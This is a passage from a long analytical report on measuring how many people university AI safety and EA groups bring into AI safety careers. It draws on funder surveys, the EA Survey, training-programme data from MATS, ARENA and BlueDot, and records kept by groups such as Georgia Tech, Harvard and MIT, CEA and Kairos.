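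Multiplying a factor of two and a half for age, two for size and two for acquaintance gives ten, which would account for the whole unweighted gap even if none of the four groups were better at changing people's careers than a group at Princeton. The factors are guesses, and some of the 11 universities are larger than MIT, so this does not show that the four groups were ordinary. A long-lived group with many former members may also be better at its work because of its age, so age and quality are not necessarily competing explanations.

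### The case for room at Princeton and MIT

Open Philanthropy concluded from the uneven scores that there might be, or might once have been, room for significantly more impact at universities like Princeton and MIT, though it noted that the groups' ages confound the comparison. The reasoning is that these universities have students as able as Harvard's, so if Harvard's groups did much more, the others were missing something that organisers could supply.

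Whether this follows depends on which explanation is right. If the other groups were merely young, they would catch up with time, and early funding would speed that up. If the difference came from the quality of organisers, the other groups had room to grow but needed good people to do it. If advisers knew fewer people from Princeton, the survey may have missed entrants from the group there, and the apparent room for growth would partly be a measurement error.

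The figures for MIT weaken the inference. About 7% of respondents had been undergraduates there, compared with about 8% each at Oxford and Cambridge, which have well over twice as many students. So MIT was already sending people into longtermist work at a high rate when the 11 universities that include it together received 12% of the credit given to groups. Some of those people may have credited a group at Harvard, which is in the same city, but most of the credit must have gone to something other than an MIT group.

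A strong MIT group in 2016 might have brought many more people into the field. It might equally have been named as an influence mostly by people who would have entered anyway. A low share of credit is consistent with either a missed opportunity or students finding the field by themselves. The funder's cautiously worded conclusion was a reasonable basis for trying a larger effort at MIT, but the survey did not estimate what that effort would achieve.

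MIT now has the larger effort. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) lists MIT's MAIA, Harvard's AISST and Berkeley's BASIS as groups that grew from reading papers together into some of the field's strongest sources of talent. This agrees with the funder's guess about MIT. But it is the opinion of two people who run a Kairos-funded project to start such groups, and they give no figures for the careers that came out of any of the three.

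### Where the groups are now

Nobody outside the funder can check whether the credit is still as concentrated in a few universities as it was in 2020. The 2023 survey's table puts all university groups in one row and names no universities, so the 82 people in that row could have come mostly from Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard or from dozens of universities.

The individual stories in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* fit either possibility. Catherine, who went on to work on AI governance, made friends in Oxford's EA group who drew her into arguments about AI safety, and someone from the group told her to apply for a research fellowship. Ryan helped run the EA group at the University of Queensland while doing a doctorate in physics. His interest shifted during that time from climate activism to nuclear winter and then to AI, and he has co-led MATS since late 2022. One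 person in his position can affect more careers than most groups do, which is a reason not to dismiss universities that produce few entrants. But Bergal chose these people because she admires their work, so their stories can't be used to estimate the proportions.

Newer figures are available on where AI safety groups are. Kairos supported organisers at more than 35 universities through the programme that preceded its Pathfinder Fellowship. In autumn 2025 alone, the fellowship had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, far more universities than the four that dominated the 2020 results.

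This spread does not follow selectivity closely. According to Chin and Rodskog, only 37 of the top 100 American universities have an AI safety group, and the top-30 universities without one have about 200,000 students in total. Their list of priority universities that lack a group includes Duke, the University of Pennsylvania and Johns Hopkins, as well as Williams and Swarthmore, two of the most selective small colleges. They name the groups at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Boston University as examples of strong groups outside the most prestigious universities. Georgia Tech, with 15 or more placements in a year, is also outside the funder's 15.

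All of these except Georgia Tech's are counts of groups and organisers. They show that the funder and Kairos have spread their support widely, but not whether the people who end up in AI safety jobs come from a similarly wide range of universities. Even with groups at 51 universities, four of them could supply half of the entrants.

A fair comparison of the groups would need the number of people who entered the field per student reached, or per dollar spent, at each university. Entrants per student reached would remove the advantage of size, and counting only each group's first five years, for example, would remove most of the advantage of age. Entrants per dollar would show whether well-funded groups produce more entrants only because they have more to spend. Neither measure would account for some universities having stronger students. That would require knowing how many people entered the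 field from the same university before it had a group, or from a similar university that never had one. The count of entrants would also have to come from a source other than recommendations by people who know the groups.

No one appears to have published such figures for more than one group, though the funder has much of the data needed. It knows which respondents credited which group, has a fuller version of the 2020 results that it offered to share on request, and has published what it paid organisers at each of more than a hundred places. It withheld some group names to protect respondents' anonymity, which is a fair concern when a group's score may come from one or two people, but it could avoid the problem by publishing totals for sets of similar universities.

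Sixty-three leading American universities, including Duke, have no AI safety group. Comparing how many people from these universities and from similar ones with groups had entered the field by, say, 2030 would probably overstate the groups' effect. Chin and Rodskog describe the student who founds a group today as someone who learned about AI safety without a local group, knew that support was available, and was willing to spend a great deal of time and become "the AI safety person" on campus. Universities with such a student probably have other interested students too, so they would send more people into the field even if the group did nothing.

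Chin and Rodskog's project could weaken the link between how keen students already are and where groups start, because it looks for founders at universities where none has come forward. If the project chose at random which universities on its list to search first, later career differences between the universities searched early and those searched last would owe little to how keen the students already were. With perhaps a few people entering these careers from each university, detecting an effect would take dozens of universities and several years. Chin and Rodskog have not announced plans to randomize the order. They hope to have new groups running in autumn 2026.

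## Entry routes in open surveys and training programmes

Rethink Priorities now runs the EA Survey, which began in 2014 and is open to anyone in the EA movement, unlike the funder's surveys, where advisers decided whose answers counted. Respondents still select themselves. Most arrive through a link on the EA Forum (the movement's main discussion site), 80,000 Hours or another EA outlet, or through an email to past participants. Rethink Priorities thinks the survey reaches too few of the less engaged, but it cannot measure the bias because nobody knows the movement's true make-up.

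Rethink Priorities asks two questions about entry routes. For "Where did you first hear about Effective Altruism?", respondents choose one answer from a list. For the other, they choose any number of factors that "were important" for getting involved. Both lists put university and city groups in the same row, as the funder's list did.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First heard from** | | | |
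| Personal contact | 16.3% | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| 80,000 Hours | 12.8% | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| Local or university group | 9% at most | close to 2024 | about 8% |
| **Important for getting involved** | | | |
| 80,000 Hours | about 50% | 58.0% | 59.2% |
| Personal contact with EAs | 35.4% | 44.0% | 45.0% |
| EA group | under 35% | 36.8% | 30.6% |

The 2020 column comes from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, in which 1,912 people answered the first question. The upper limits for groups are based on the options that ranked above them. Sleegers and Moss report in *EA Survey 2022* that more than 3,500 people took part that year, and 2,078 took part in 2024.

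Groups have become a more common route into EA over the longer run. About 3% of respondents in 2015 had first heard of EA from a group, and about 10% in 2014 called a group important for getting involved. The fall from 36.8% to 30.6% between the last two waves may partly reflect who took the survey. About 15% of respondents in 2024 came from Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose readers often have little to do with EA groups. Without them, the 2024 figure for groups is 33.4%. The share of students among respondents also fell.

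In 2020, 2022 and 2024 at least half of respondents credited 80,000 Hours, which also sends many people to the survey. When Rethink Priorities excluded the 2024 respondents who had followed a link from 80,000 Hours, its share on the "important" question fell from 59.2% to 53.2%. This overcorrects, because people who got involved through 80,000 Hours also tend to hear about the survey there. In 2022, about 7.5% of respondents came through groups' own links. Removing them would lower the share who ticked "EA group" only from 36.8% to about 32%, even if every one of them had ticked it.

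### Why the same groups get 8%, 18%, 25% and 31%

In 2024 Rethink Priorities also asked what had most helped respondents to have a positive impact in the past 12 months, and 18.2% ticked a local group. With the funder's 2023 result, that makes four quite different figures for groups. Most of the gap between them disappears after dividing by the number of answers each person gave:

| Question | Answers allowed | Respondents naming a group | Average answers per person | Groups' share of all answers |
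|---|---|---|---|---|
| First heard of EA (2024) | One, from a list | about 8% | 1 | about 8% |
| Important for getting involved (2024) | Any number, from a list | 30.6% | 3.7 | about 8% |
| Helped most in past 12 months (2024) | Any number, from a list | 18.2% | 2.7 | about 7% |
| Most important career influences (funder, 2023) | Four, without a list | 25% | 4 at most | at least 6% |

The gap between the 31% who ticked the group as something that mattered and the 8% who named it as their first contact mostly reflects the number of answers each question allowed. Respondents could tick everything that mattered, but could name only one first contact, so they had to choose between the group, a friend, a book and a podcast. The percentages for the tick-all question therefore add up to about 370%.

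The questions also cover different moments in a person's life. Adam, the Harvard student who went on to Redwood Research, had worried about superintelligent AI since childhood. He could not have named HAIST's reading group as the place he first heard of the idea, but he probably would have named it as important for getting involved. This pattern is common in the EA Survey. Even if everyone who first heard of EA from a group also ticked "EA group" as important, about three-quarters of those who ticked it had first heard of EA elsewhere. Groups seem to do more to draw in people who already know of EA than to introduce new people to it.

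Of the 111 people in 2024 who said they first heard of EA from a group and explained how, nine mentioned a fellowship. The proportion was similar in 2020, and more people mentioned an event or a freshers' fair (the start-of-year event where student societies recruit). Students have usually heard of EA by the time they apply for a fellowship, perhaps at the stall where they signed up. Few would therefore name a fellowship as their first contact, even if it did the most to persuade them.

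The categories also overlap. Among people who first heard of EA from a personal contact and gave details, about a third named a friend, who may have been a member of a student group. EA Cambridge's 2021 online seminar on AI safety had 168 participants, most of them outside the UK, and a participant might reasonably tick "EA group", "online EA community" or no category.

The question about the past 12 months has a different flaw for this purpose, because it leaves out most people whose careers began in a group. For example, a researcher who joined a student group in 2016 and has worked at a lab since 2020 can't truthfully name the group as an influence on the past year.

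Of the four questions, the funder's, about the four most important influences, is the most relevant to careers because it is about large effects and has no time limit. Respondents could also name a parent, a supervisor or a trait of their own, so a share of 25% for groups is more impressive than 31% on a tick-all list of EA-related options. But the funder's invitees were unusually likely to have met the programmes that recommended them, which weakens that comparison.

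Groups came ahead of 80,000 Hours in the funder's 2023 survey, but only about half as many EA Survey respondents tick groups as tick 80,000 Hours. The question format may explain some of this difference, because groups did better in the funder's 2020 survey when people answered from memory than when they saw a list. Groups can matter more to each person they reach, but they reach fewer people than an organisation with a popular website and podcast, which nearly everyone has come across and most will tick.

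### Highly engaged respondents credit groups more

Rethink Priorities asks respondents to place themselves on a five-point scale of engagement with EA and treats the top two points as highly engaged. In 2024 these respondents were about twice as likely as the rest to say a group was important for getting them involved:

| Important for getting involved | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
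| EA group | 40.5% | 19.0% |
| Personal contact with EAs | 60.9% | 26.5% |
| 80,000 Hours | 62.1% | 55.8% |
| GiveWell (a charity evaluator) | 30.9% | 38.2% |

The gap is smaller for first contact, at 10.1% against 6.4%. Rethink Priorities found the same pattern for involvement in 2020, when groups and personal contact stood out among the most engaged. The pattern recurred in 2022.

A commenter on *EA Survey 2022* objected that the result may be circular, because the engagement scale refers to EA activities. A member of the survey team replied that the scale gives regular attendance at a local group as an example of *moderate* engagement, below the cut-off for the highly engaged category, so attending meetings does not by itself put anyone in that category. The team member also noted that more people had read an EA book than attended a group, yet more credited groups than books with getting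 them involved.

That deals with ordinary members but not with organisers. The descriptions of the top two points include organising an EA meetup and helping to lead a group full time as examples. Someone who runs a group is therefore more likely to count as highly engaged, and organisers also have reasons to say a group mattered to them. Rethink Priorities could test how much this matters by repeating the comparison without current and former organisers.

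Even without circularity, the difference could arise because groups make people more committed or because people who are already keen seek out groups and stay in them. Highly engaged respondents also ticked more factors of almost every kind, because they have come across more of EA. But their rate for 80,000 Hours was only slightly higher, which suggests that this exposure alone does not explain why their rate for groups was twice as high. An analysis of the 2020 survey found that engagement was highest among people who had got involved at about 20, the age of most student recruits, but it could not rule out that the less engaged among them had since dropped out.

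The overall figure also depends on who takes the survey. The figures of 40.5% for highly engaged respondents and 19.0% for the rest average out to 30.6% only if a little over half of respondents were highly engaged. If the true proportion in the movement were a fifth, about 23% of its members would credit a group. This bias may matter less for estimating careers, since the people who go on to work in longtermist fields are mostly highly engaged, but it means that the survey cannot give a share for the EA movement in general.

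### From joining EA to working on AI

Getting involved in EA does not always lead to paid work on AI safety. In 2024, 28.7% of respondents said that their main approach to doing good was full-time work on an impactful cause, a category that includes global health and animal welfare. Another 26.5% mainly gave money. A respondent who ticks "EA group" may therefore be a donor, a student or an AI researcher, and only the AI researcher counts as an entrant.

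Rethink Priorities publishes these routes by gender, race and engagement but not by cause, so its results do not show whether people working on AI credit groups more than others do. It offers to run further analyses on request. A breakdown by cause would matter because about 60% of the longtermists in earlier surveys had previously prioritised something else. If a group introduced a student to EA through malaria nets and she moved to AI three years later, the group is part of how she reached AI, though it may not have influenced her change of cause.

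The results also do not connect entry routes with universities. In 2024, 1,652 respondents named at least one university they had attended. Oxford was the most common at 4.7%, followed by Cambridge at 3.5% and Harvard at 2.4%, and almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one in the world's top 25. As in 2019, attendance was much less concentrated than in the funder's 2020 sample.

The age at which people got involved sets a looser limit on how many could have started in student groups. Half of respondents in 2024 had got involved in EA at 24 or older, and recent recruits have been older still, at about 28 on average. Some will have joined a group during a master's degree or doctorate, but undergraduate groups are not the main source of recruits if half of members join after the usual undergraduate years.

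The survey could be more useful if it followed the same people over time. Most respondents give an email address or log in, so Rethink Priorities can match their answers between waves and could see, for example, whether a student who ticked "EA group" in 2022 had an AI safety job by 2026. Many people would drop out of the data, as about three-quarters of the 2022 respondents could not be matched in 2024. Some had left EA and others had just not taken the survey again, and it is hard to tell which.

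### What training programmes know about their applicants

Training programmes such as MATS avoid the problem of scope, because nearly everyone who applies wants to work on AI safety. People also apply at a useful point, after a student group might have influenced them and before most have a job. None of these programmes appears to have published the share of its applicants or participants who came through a university group.

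MATS (2026) published 31 analyses of how it selects fellows, drawing on five cohorts of applications, mentors' evaluations, publications and an alumni survey. For summer 2026, MATS asked applicants about their previous involvement with AI safety courses, programmes and organisations. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places.

MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tested whether applicants who ticked more kinds of engagement were more likely to be on at least one research team's ranked list. A randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher count than a randomly chosen unranked one about 52.5% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. The length of time applicants had spent on AI safety was a little better as a predictor, at about 60%.

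This is weak evidence about student groups. MATS itself points out that someone who spent three years running a group could tick fewer boxes than someone who briefly tried three programmes, and the published results do not separate groups from anything else. The finding is also about which applicants succeeded, whereas a group's main effect may be to get students to apply. The form also mistakenly showed applicants who ticked "research program" the follow-up questions about courses, and vice versa, so the details are unreliable for anyone who did not tick both.

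In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed 123 alumni, from its first cohort onwards, about where they work, what they have published, whether they have received funding and how MATS helped them. The benefits they named most often were research or technical skill (32 people), a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). Respondents were self-selected, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its own effect. The survey does not cover what alumni did before MATS, so an alumnus who had met his future mentor at a student retreat would appear only as someone MATS had helped.

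MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants for winter 2023-24. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 38% of them had at most a bachelor's degree or were still studying for one, 30% had or were working towards a master's, and 28% had or were working towards a doctorate. Almost half were students, so many had recently been at a university that might have had a student group, but these figures don't show whether any of them had joined one.

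ARENA, an intensive course in machine-learning engineering for AI safety, takes people at an even later stage. Its seventh round had about 370 applications for 30 places. According to the *ARENA 7.0 Impact Report*, only one participant was a current undergraduate, down from four in the previous round. Seven had or were working towards a doctorate, and seven had more than a year's experience as software engineers. Student groups may still have mattered, because a doctoral student of 27 could have joined one at 19. A programme that records only a person's current position will miss this.

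BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, followed up the 342 people it accepted onto its 2022 course. It had asked them for a CV or LinkedIn profile, their experience in AI safety and their career plans, and judged that 18 (5%) already worked in the field. Many students list societies on their CVs, so BlueDot could probably estimate how many participants had belonged to a group, but its published analysis covers what they did after the course.

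These programmes could easily add a question about student groups to their application forms. *SPAR Spring 2026* announced more than 130 research projects, the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship up to then, and some SPAR applicants also apply to MATS. If both programmes asked "Were you a member of an AI safety or EA group at university, which one, and in which years?", they would learn within a year how many of the people trying to enter the field had been in a group, and whether former members win places more often than other applicants with similar qualifications. Asking for the years would help to separate students whom a group introduced to the subject from those who joined after deciding to work on it. The funder's surveys and the EA Survey's list of routes do not make this distinction.

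## What groups record about their own members

Training programmes have not published how many of their applicants came from student groups, but some groups have recorded where their members went. The fullest record comes from Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, which published data on applications, acceptances, retention and placements for the 2025-26 academic year.

### From 169 fellows to 15 placements

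The group ran its technical and policy courses in both semesters:

| Round | Applied | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Still attending at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, technical | 150 | about 58 | 39% | about 29 |
| Autumn, policy | 94 | about 22 | 23% | about 19 |
| Spring, technical | 88 | 68 | 77% | about 34 |
| Spring, policy | 27 | 21 | 78% | about 18 |
| All rounds | 359 | about 169 | 47% | about 100 |

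The last column applies the group's rough retention rates (50% for technical, 85% for policy) to each round. The group reported at least 15 placements, or about nine for every 100 people it accepted.

The 15 are not necessarily among the 169, so these figures do not show that a student who joins has about a one in 11 chance of ending up in the field. Only one of the group's three "major success stories" has a documented link to the course that supplies the 169. The student who is now METR's chief of staff was already on the organising team in 2024-25, before any of the four rounds began. Another came in through a personal friendship with an organiser. The third, Glenn Matlin, is a doctoral student whom two organisers met to hear about his research. According to a Georgia Tech news article from April 2026, he took the fellowship at some point, and he credits it with helping him apply to MATS.

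The organisers also say they have struggled to get fellowship graduates into meaningful research unless the graduates joined the organising team. They asked graduates to choose mentors from SPAR's project list, propose ideas and spend a week or two on a research sprint, and offered to help them find outside mentors. None of the graduates pursued a project independently. This suggests that many of the placements came from a small core of organisers and longer-standing members. If, say, ten of the 15 placements went to people who had joined before autumn 2025, the rounds in the table would have produced five placements so far, a rate of 3%.

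The ratio could also be too low as a forecast for the 169. Across the four rounds, 70 were undergraduates, 52 master's students, 20 doctoral students and 27 not students. Most of the undergraduates have at least another year of study before they look for a full-time job, and the spring intake had only a few months to find anything before the group published its figures. Some may enter the field in 2028 or later, when nobody is likely to connect their jobs with a course they took in 2026.

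Averaging the rounds also hides a difference in selectivity. The group accepted about a third of applicants in autumn and more than three-quarters in spring, mainly because fewer people applied in spring. A lower placement rate for the spring intake would therefore not necessarily mean the course had got worse. Similarly, a group that turns most applicants away will report a higher placement rate than one that admits everybody, even if both place the same number of people.

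The organisers call 2025-26 an outlier, but it is hard to say how far it was from a normal year because their account of 2024-25 has no count of placements. In 2024-25 they received more than 160 applications for the technical course and ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students, or about 100 to 130 people. They estimated that fewer than 20% of fellows became engaged members, although more than 90% of engaged members had been fellows. At most about 25 people from that intake would have become engaged, and the number who later found work in AI safety is unknown. Chance also matters with numbers this small, since even if all 15 placements had come from the 169, the margin of error on the 9% would be about four percentage points either way.

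The group's upskilling course, since dropped, suggests that participants' enthusiasm is an unreliable measure of outcomes. In spring 2025, when eight people had joined the machine-learning study groups, the organisers reported that most of them planned to become full-time AI safety researchers after graduating. About 40 people eventually took part, and two still work with the group. That figure measures retention, so it would count someone who left for a job at an AI company as lost. But the organisers closed the course, which they would have had good reason to keep if many participants had taken such jobs.

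### When a placement counts as entry

The group's list of destinations mixes jobs with temporary fellowships and grants, and it does not show how many members went to each of the 11 organisations and programmes on it. Some of these, such as ERA and Pivotal, run fellowships that people take to get a job later. The list also includes the Georgia House of Representatives and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, and work at either may not involve AI.

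Any of these placements might be a good result for a student, and it is reasonable for a group advising second-year undergraduates to produce mostly temporary ones. But adding them up does not give a number of careers, because some may not last. A three-month fellowship is paid work on AI safety, so it meets a loose definition of entry, but the fellow may go back to a software job afterwards.

Annual placement totals also count some people more than once. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traced more than 600 alumni of late-stage fellowships such as MATS, ERA and Pivotal through their LinkedIn profiles, and about a fifth had done at least one other fellowship. Someone who did SPAR one year, ERA the next and MATS the year after would count as three placements, even if they never went on to a career in the field. Georgia Tech's METR employee did the Astra Fellowship first, so two of the entries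 on the group's list may refer to the same person.

Some people also leave the field. Stanford EA's alumni page includes someone who set up AI safety programming at MIT and Harvard and now works on strengthening democracy at Civitech. He should be counted among people who have ever worked in the field, but not among those working in it today. Either count is reasonable if the publisher gives its date and says which one it is.

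### Harvard, MIT and the other well-known groups

The Harvard and MIT groups described their first large intake in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, published in late 2022. They reported growing in three months from about 15 students reading papers together into two organisations with more than a dozen organisers, each working over ten hours a week. Their technical course drew over 230 applicants and enrolled about 130 in 13 weekly reading groups. About 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote the update. Their governance course went from 15 participants to 14.

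Those retention rates, 46% and 93%, are close to Georgia Tech's 50% and 85% three years later. Losing about half the participants seems to be normal for a technical course, even when nearly all the facilitators have done research on the subject. More people dropped out at MIT than at Harvard. The organisers suggested that the reasons included a later start, the lack of an office and fewer friends joining together. They also noticed that participants' favourite material, on interpretability, came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many had left.

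The 2022 account's only evidence on careers is statements of intent. The two groups held retreats that 85 people attended, and several participants at each said they were significantly more likely to pursue work in AI alignment or a related field. The organisers could have measured little else three months after the intake. But people are at their most enthusiastic just after a weekend with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and those who had stopped attending the course were probably under-represented.

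The groups have not since published enough information for anyone to follow up that intake. In March 2023, The Harvard Crimson reported that the Harvard team had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, with roughly 50 other students in its fellowship. AISST (2024), the same group under its new name, reported that members had released more than 24 technical papers and governance works since 1 June that year, and that undergraduates had led or contributed substantially to many of them. Papers are better evidence than intentions because they have dates and anyone can check them. It is still hard to estimate the number of careers from them, since one student can account for several papers, and an undergraduate who publishes on AI safety may go on to work in finance. Georgia Tech's 13 conference papers in two years have the same limitation.

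MAIA reports that its members and alumni have gone to OpenAI, Anthropic, METR, Redwood Research, the AI Futures Project and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The list doesn't show how many people went to these employers, and some of them may have been independent researchers who already worked on AI safety when they joined MAIA.

Stanford EA's alumni page has several unfinished entries headed "Alumni Name", including one for an unnamed grantmaker at "a major EA-aligned foundation". Cambridge AI Safety Hub claims in *CAISH Full-Time Leadership*, an application form for a third full-time organiser, that it has built one of the UK's most active talent pipelines in AI safety, for professionals as well as students. None of the groups at Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge or Berkeley appears to have published how many people from a given intake went on to work in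 the field.

The groups with the strongest reputations have published less about outcomes than Georgia Tech has, though their results are not necessarily worse. Organisers have a year or two in the role, a degree to finish and no obvious reason to look up what happened to people who joined before them. Some groups also stop running for a while, and membership lists are often lost when organisers leave without successors. CEA gave extra support to ten groups at leading universities and found that two of them had received no applications for their introductory fellowships in autumn 2023. It later listed Stanford EA among the groups it had helped to revive.

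### CEA's count of highly engaged members

Organisations that support many groups are better placed to keep records. For years, CEA's main measure has been the number of highly engaged members in each group, which it collects by asking the organisers.

The most precise public definition of something similar comes from *Growth and engagement in EA groups*, CEA's census of groups at the end of 2022. To count as an "engaged EA", a person had to have done all of the following:

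- spent at least 100 hours on EA content, such as fellowship readings, talks or podcasts
- taken at least one significant step in which EA ideas played a major role: pledging a share of income to charity, applying for a particular job or internship, choosing a degree, or volunteering at least six hours a week on EA projects
- attended an event or had a one-to-one meeting with the group at least twice in the past year.

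By this definition, organisers at 177 groups of all kinds estimated that their groups had 2,078 engaged members in total, up from 864 across 133 groups in 2020. The average was 12 per group, but the median was six because a few groups had very large numbers. The 13 groups with the most engaged members each had funded organisers equivalent to at least one full-time post.

Being counted as engaged is much weaker evidence that a member entered the field than being counted as placed. A member can qualify as engaged by applying for a job without getting it, and doesn't have to choose a career in a longtermist field. The hours can come from podcasts heard before joining, so a group can count someone who was already committed if they attend two events in a year. Organisers also count themselves, and a student who belongs to both a university group and a city group can appear in both groups' totals.

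CEA was sceptical of its own earlier version of the measure. *Retrospective* (Joris, McCurdy and McKinnon, 2023) describes a programme that trained organisers at 63 mostly new university groups in autumn 2022. Organisers at 27 of the groups reported 104 to 119 highly engaged members, of whom 55 to 66 had become highly engaged that semester, or about two per group. The 36 groups that did not answer may well have had fewer. CEA staff thought organisers tended to overestimate and interpreted the definition very differently from one another. They estimated that 15 to 25 people would not have become highly engaged without a group, and called this a very rough guess.

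CEA has nevertheless used the measure as a target. In October 2024, CEA set out what it wanted from pilot groups at ten leading universities, including Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford, Harvard and MIT. By 2026-27, each should have at least eight new highly engaged people a year taking significant actions motivated by EA, and at least 50 students completing the introductory fellowship. The model was the Stanford EA of 2020 and the Cambridge EA of 2021, which CEA regarded as standout groups. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, give the results for 2024 and 2025, alongside those for a much larger number of groups that receive lighter support:

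| | Pilot groups, 2024 | Pilot groups, 2025 | Other supported groups, 2024 | Other supported groups, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at introductory events | 205 | 638 | about 1,000 | about 1,500 |
| Graduates of introductory fellowships | 113 | 235 | about 650 | about 700 |
| Highly engaged members | 36 | 84 | about 200 | about 275 |

The number of graduates at pilot groups rose 108% from 2024 to 2025. CEA's table gives the growth as 209%, but that is the 2025 figure as a percentage of the 2024 one. The table's growth figures for highly engaged members have the same error. Part of the growth came from CEA supporting more groups in both programmes. If the pilot still had ten groups in 2025, they averaged about eight highly engaged members and 24 graduates each. The average of eight would meet the target only if all of those members were new that year.

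These figures also don't show what share of graduates become highly engaged, because many of the 84 highly engaged members probably took the fellowship in an earlier year. Dividing 84 by the 235 graduates gives 36%, and dividing it by the 113 people who graduated in 2024 gives 74%, but neither percentage describes what happened to an actual set of students. Georgia Tech's 9% doesn't either, for the same reason.

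### CEA's count of people in high-impact jobs

CEA now also counts people who hold a job it considers high-impact, according to public LinkedIn data, and who took part in one of its programmes in the previous three calendar years. This figure rose from about 2,250 in 2024 to about 2,700 in 2025. The 2025 figure is partly an extrapolation, because CEA lost access in November to the data it needed.

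CEA's total is much closer to a count of careers than anything the groups publish, but it is of little use for judging the groups. Taking part can mean as little as clicking a link in the EA newsletter or logging in to the EA Forum, so someone who had already worked at a lab for ten years would qualify after one click. CEA estimates that about 30% of the growth came from people who already had such jobs when they first engaged with its programmes. The total covers all causes, including global health and animal welfare, and CEA does not claim to have caused the career changes.

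The three-year window is also too short for students. Someone who finished an introductory fellowship in 2021 and started her first job in 2025 would be counted only if she had used another CEA programme in between. An organisation tracking university groups would need a window at least as long as a degree.

CEA seems to know that it needs better data. In early 2026, Rory Fenton, a new CEA staff member, wrote that he had joined to build a monitoring and evaluation function and that measuring career changes and donations was a top priority. After the 2022 census, CEA also launched a survey of group members to find out what groups achieve, but it does not appear to have published results showing what work those members went on to do.

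### The 80 people Kairos found in full-time roles

Kairos, which now funds and mentors organisers of AI safety groups, has published the most direct count of entry into AI safety. In 2026 it reported that about 80 people had taken full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes, a figure it calls conservative. Kairos gathered the data from all its past programmes and had an AI agent search for participants who now worked in AI safety. Staff then checked each case by hand, including whether Kairos considered the employer committed to the mission.

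Kairos's definition of entry is stricter than Georgia Tech's because it excludes fellowships and grants. But the 80 people counted are not all members of student groups. Kairos also runs SPAR, which accepts applicants from anywhere, and has taken over a series of workshops for people moving into AI safety and biosecurity. Its programme for groups, Pathfinder, supports organisers, so an ordinary member who went straight from a campus reading group into a job would not appear in the data unless she had also taken part in another Kairos programme.

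Kairos also does not report how many participants its 80 entrants came from. SPAR alone expects to accept well over 500 people in its latest round, and Pathfinder grew from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. The 80 would be 10% of participants if 800 people had gone through all the programmes early enough to have found a job, and 5% if 1,600 had. A growing organisation will report a rising number of entrants even if each person's chances stay the same, so the number of participants in each round is needed to tell whether those chances have changed.

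How long members need to be followed depends partly on how quickly they enter the field. Kairos used to think that the most promising participants took one to three years to have an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, Chin and Rodskog's project to find founders for new groups, similarly claims that the strongest students fairly often move from a vague interest to a full-time job within six to 12 months. In 2025, however, an organiser at the University of Chicago estimated that a very junior student would take at least three years to reach an organisation that does good research.

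These estimates are compatible because they concern different people. Kairos is describing roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top 30% of Pathfinder's organisers, and it counts leaving university to work on AI safety as impact. Most members of an introductory fellowship are much closer to Chicago's very junior students. Kairos has also existed only since mid-2024, so everyone it has seen enter the field after its programmes did so within about two years. People who take longer have not had time to appear in its figures, which makes the typical delay look shorter than it is. Kairos says that people are converting faster than when it started, and it may well be right, but its figures are not enough to distinguish a real change from the effect of its short history.

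### What a usable record would need

Calculating an entry rate requires a fixed cohort, such as everyone the Georgia Tech group accepted onto its course in autumn 2025. Organisers would list the names when the course starts, remove duplicates, and note who was already working or doing research in AI safety. They would not add anyone later, even someone who became closely involved. Organisers and members who never took the course could form a second cohort with its own rate.

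The group would also have to decide what counts as entering the field before looking anyone up. A reasonable rule would be a paid position of at least a year, mainly on AI safety, with doctorates on the subject in a separate column and short fellowships in another. All 15 of Georgia Tech's placements could then be listed without readers mistaking them for 15 careers. Each outcome needs a date so that the group can report the share of participants in such work one, two and four years after the course. Comparing a 2022 intake with a 2025 intake is fair only after the same number of years.

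Following up the people who left takes the most work and makes the most difference. Suppose that in autumn 2028 Georgia Tech's organisers look for all 169 people, find 120 of them, and learn that 12 of those, or 10%, have entered the field. If none of the missing 49 had entered, the true rate would be 7%, and if all of them had, it would be 36%. The lower end is far more plausible, since people in AI safety can more easily find others who work in the field. Organisers should publish the number of missing people along with the rate. A group that follows only its active members leaves out about half of its technical students and will report a rate that is too high.

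None of this requires much new technology. Kairos's search could start from a group's old application list as easily as from its own programme data. Kairos is also piloting Talent Commons, a database through which organisations can share information about programme participants with their consent, and suggests that the database could one day track the effects of programmes. If student groups entered everyone they accepted, including those who dropped out, the records would no longer be lost when organisers graduate and take their lists with them. Because participants can opt out, the database would still need to show how many had.

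The best cohort for a first attempt at measuring an entry rate may be the roughly 130 people who enrolled in the Harvard and MIT technical course in autumn 2022. About 70 of them had stopped attending by the time the organisers wrote their account. Four years have passed, so nearly all the undergraduates in the course should have graduated. If the organisers still have the list, looking up everyone on it, including those who left, would give the first published entry rate for an AI safety group at either university.

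## What would have happened without the group

Some members of a student group would have gone into AI safety anyway, so tracing everyone the group recruited would not show how many careers it changed. Nobody can observe the same student both with and without the group, so every estimate of the counterfactual share (the fraction of entrants who would not have entered without the group) needs a substitute for the missing case. Evaluators have used participants' own guesses, plans people wrote down beforehand, and applicants a programme rejected.

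### Conversions, speed-ups and losses

A group can convert someone who would never have entered the field, speed up someone who was coming anyway, or put off someone who would otherwise have joined. Suppose a group takes in 100 students and ten end up working on AI safety. Four of the ten would have become ordinary software engineers without the group, so the counterfactual share is 40%. The other six were coming anyway, but three of them arrived a year earlier than they would have. One of the other 90 had planned a career in AI safety until a bad retreat changed her mind. The group has added a net three people to the field and three years of earlier work, but its records would list only the ten entrants.

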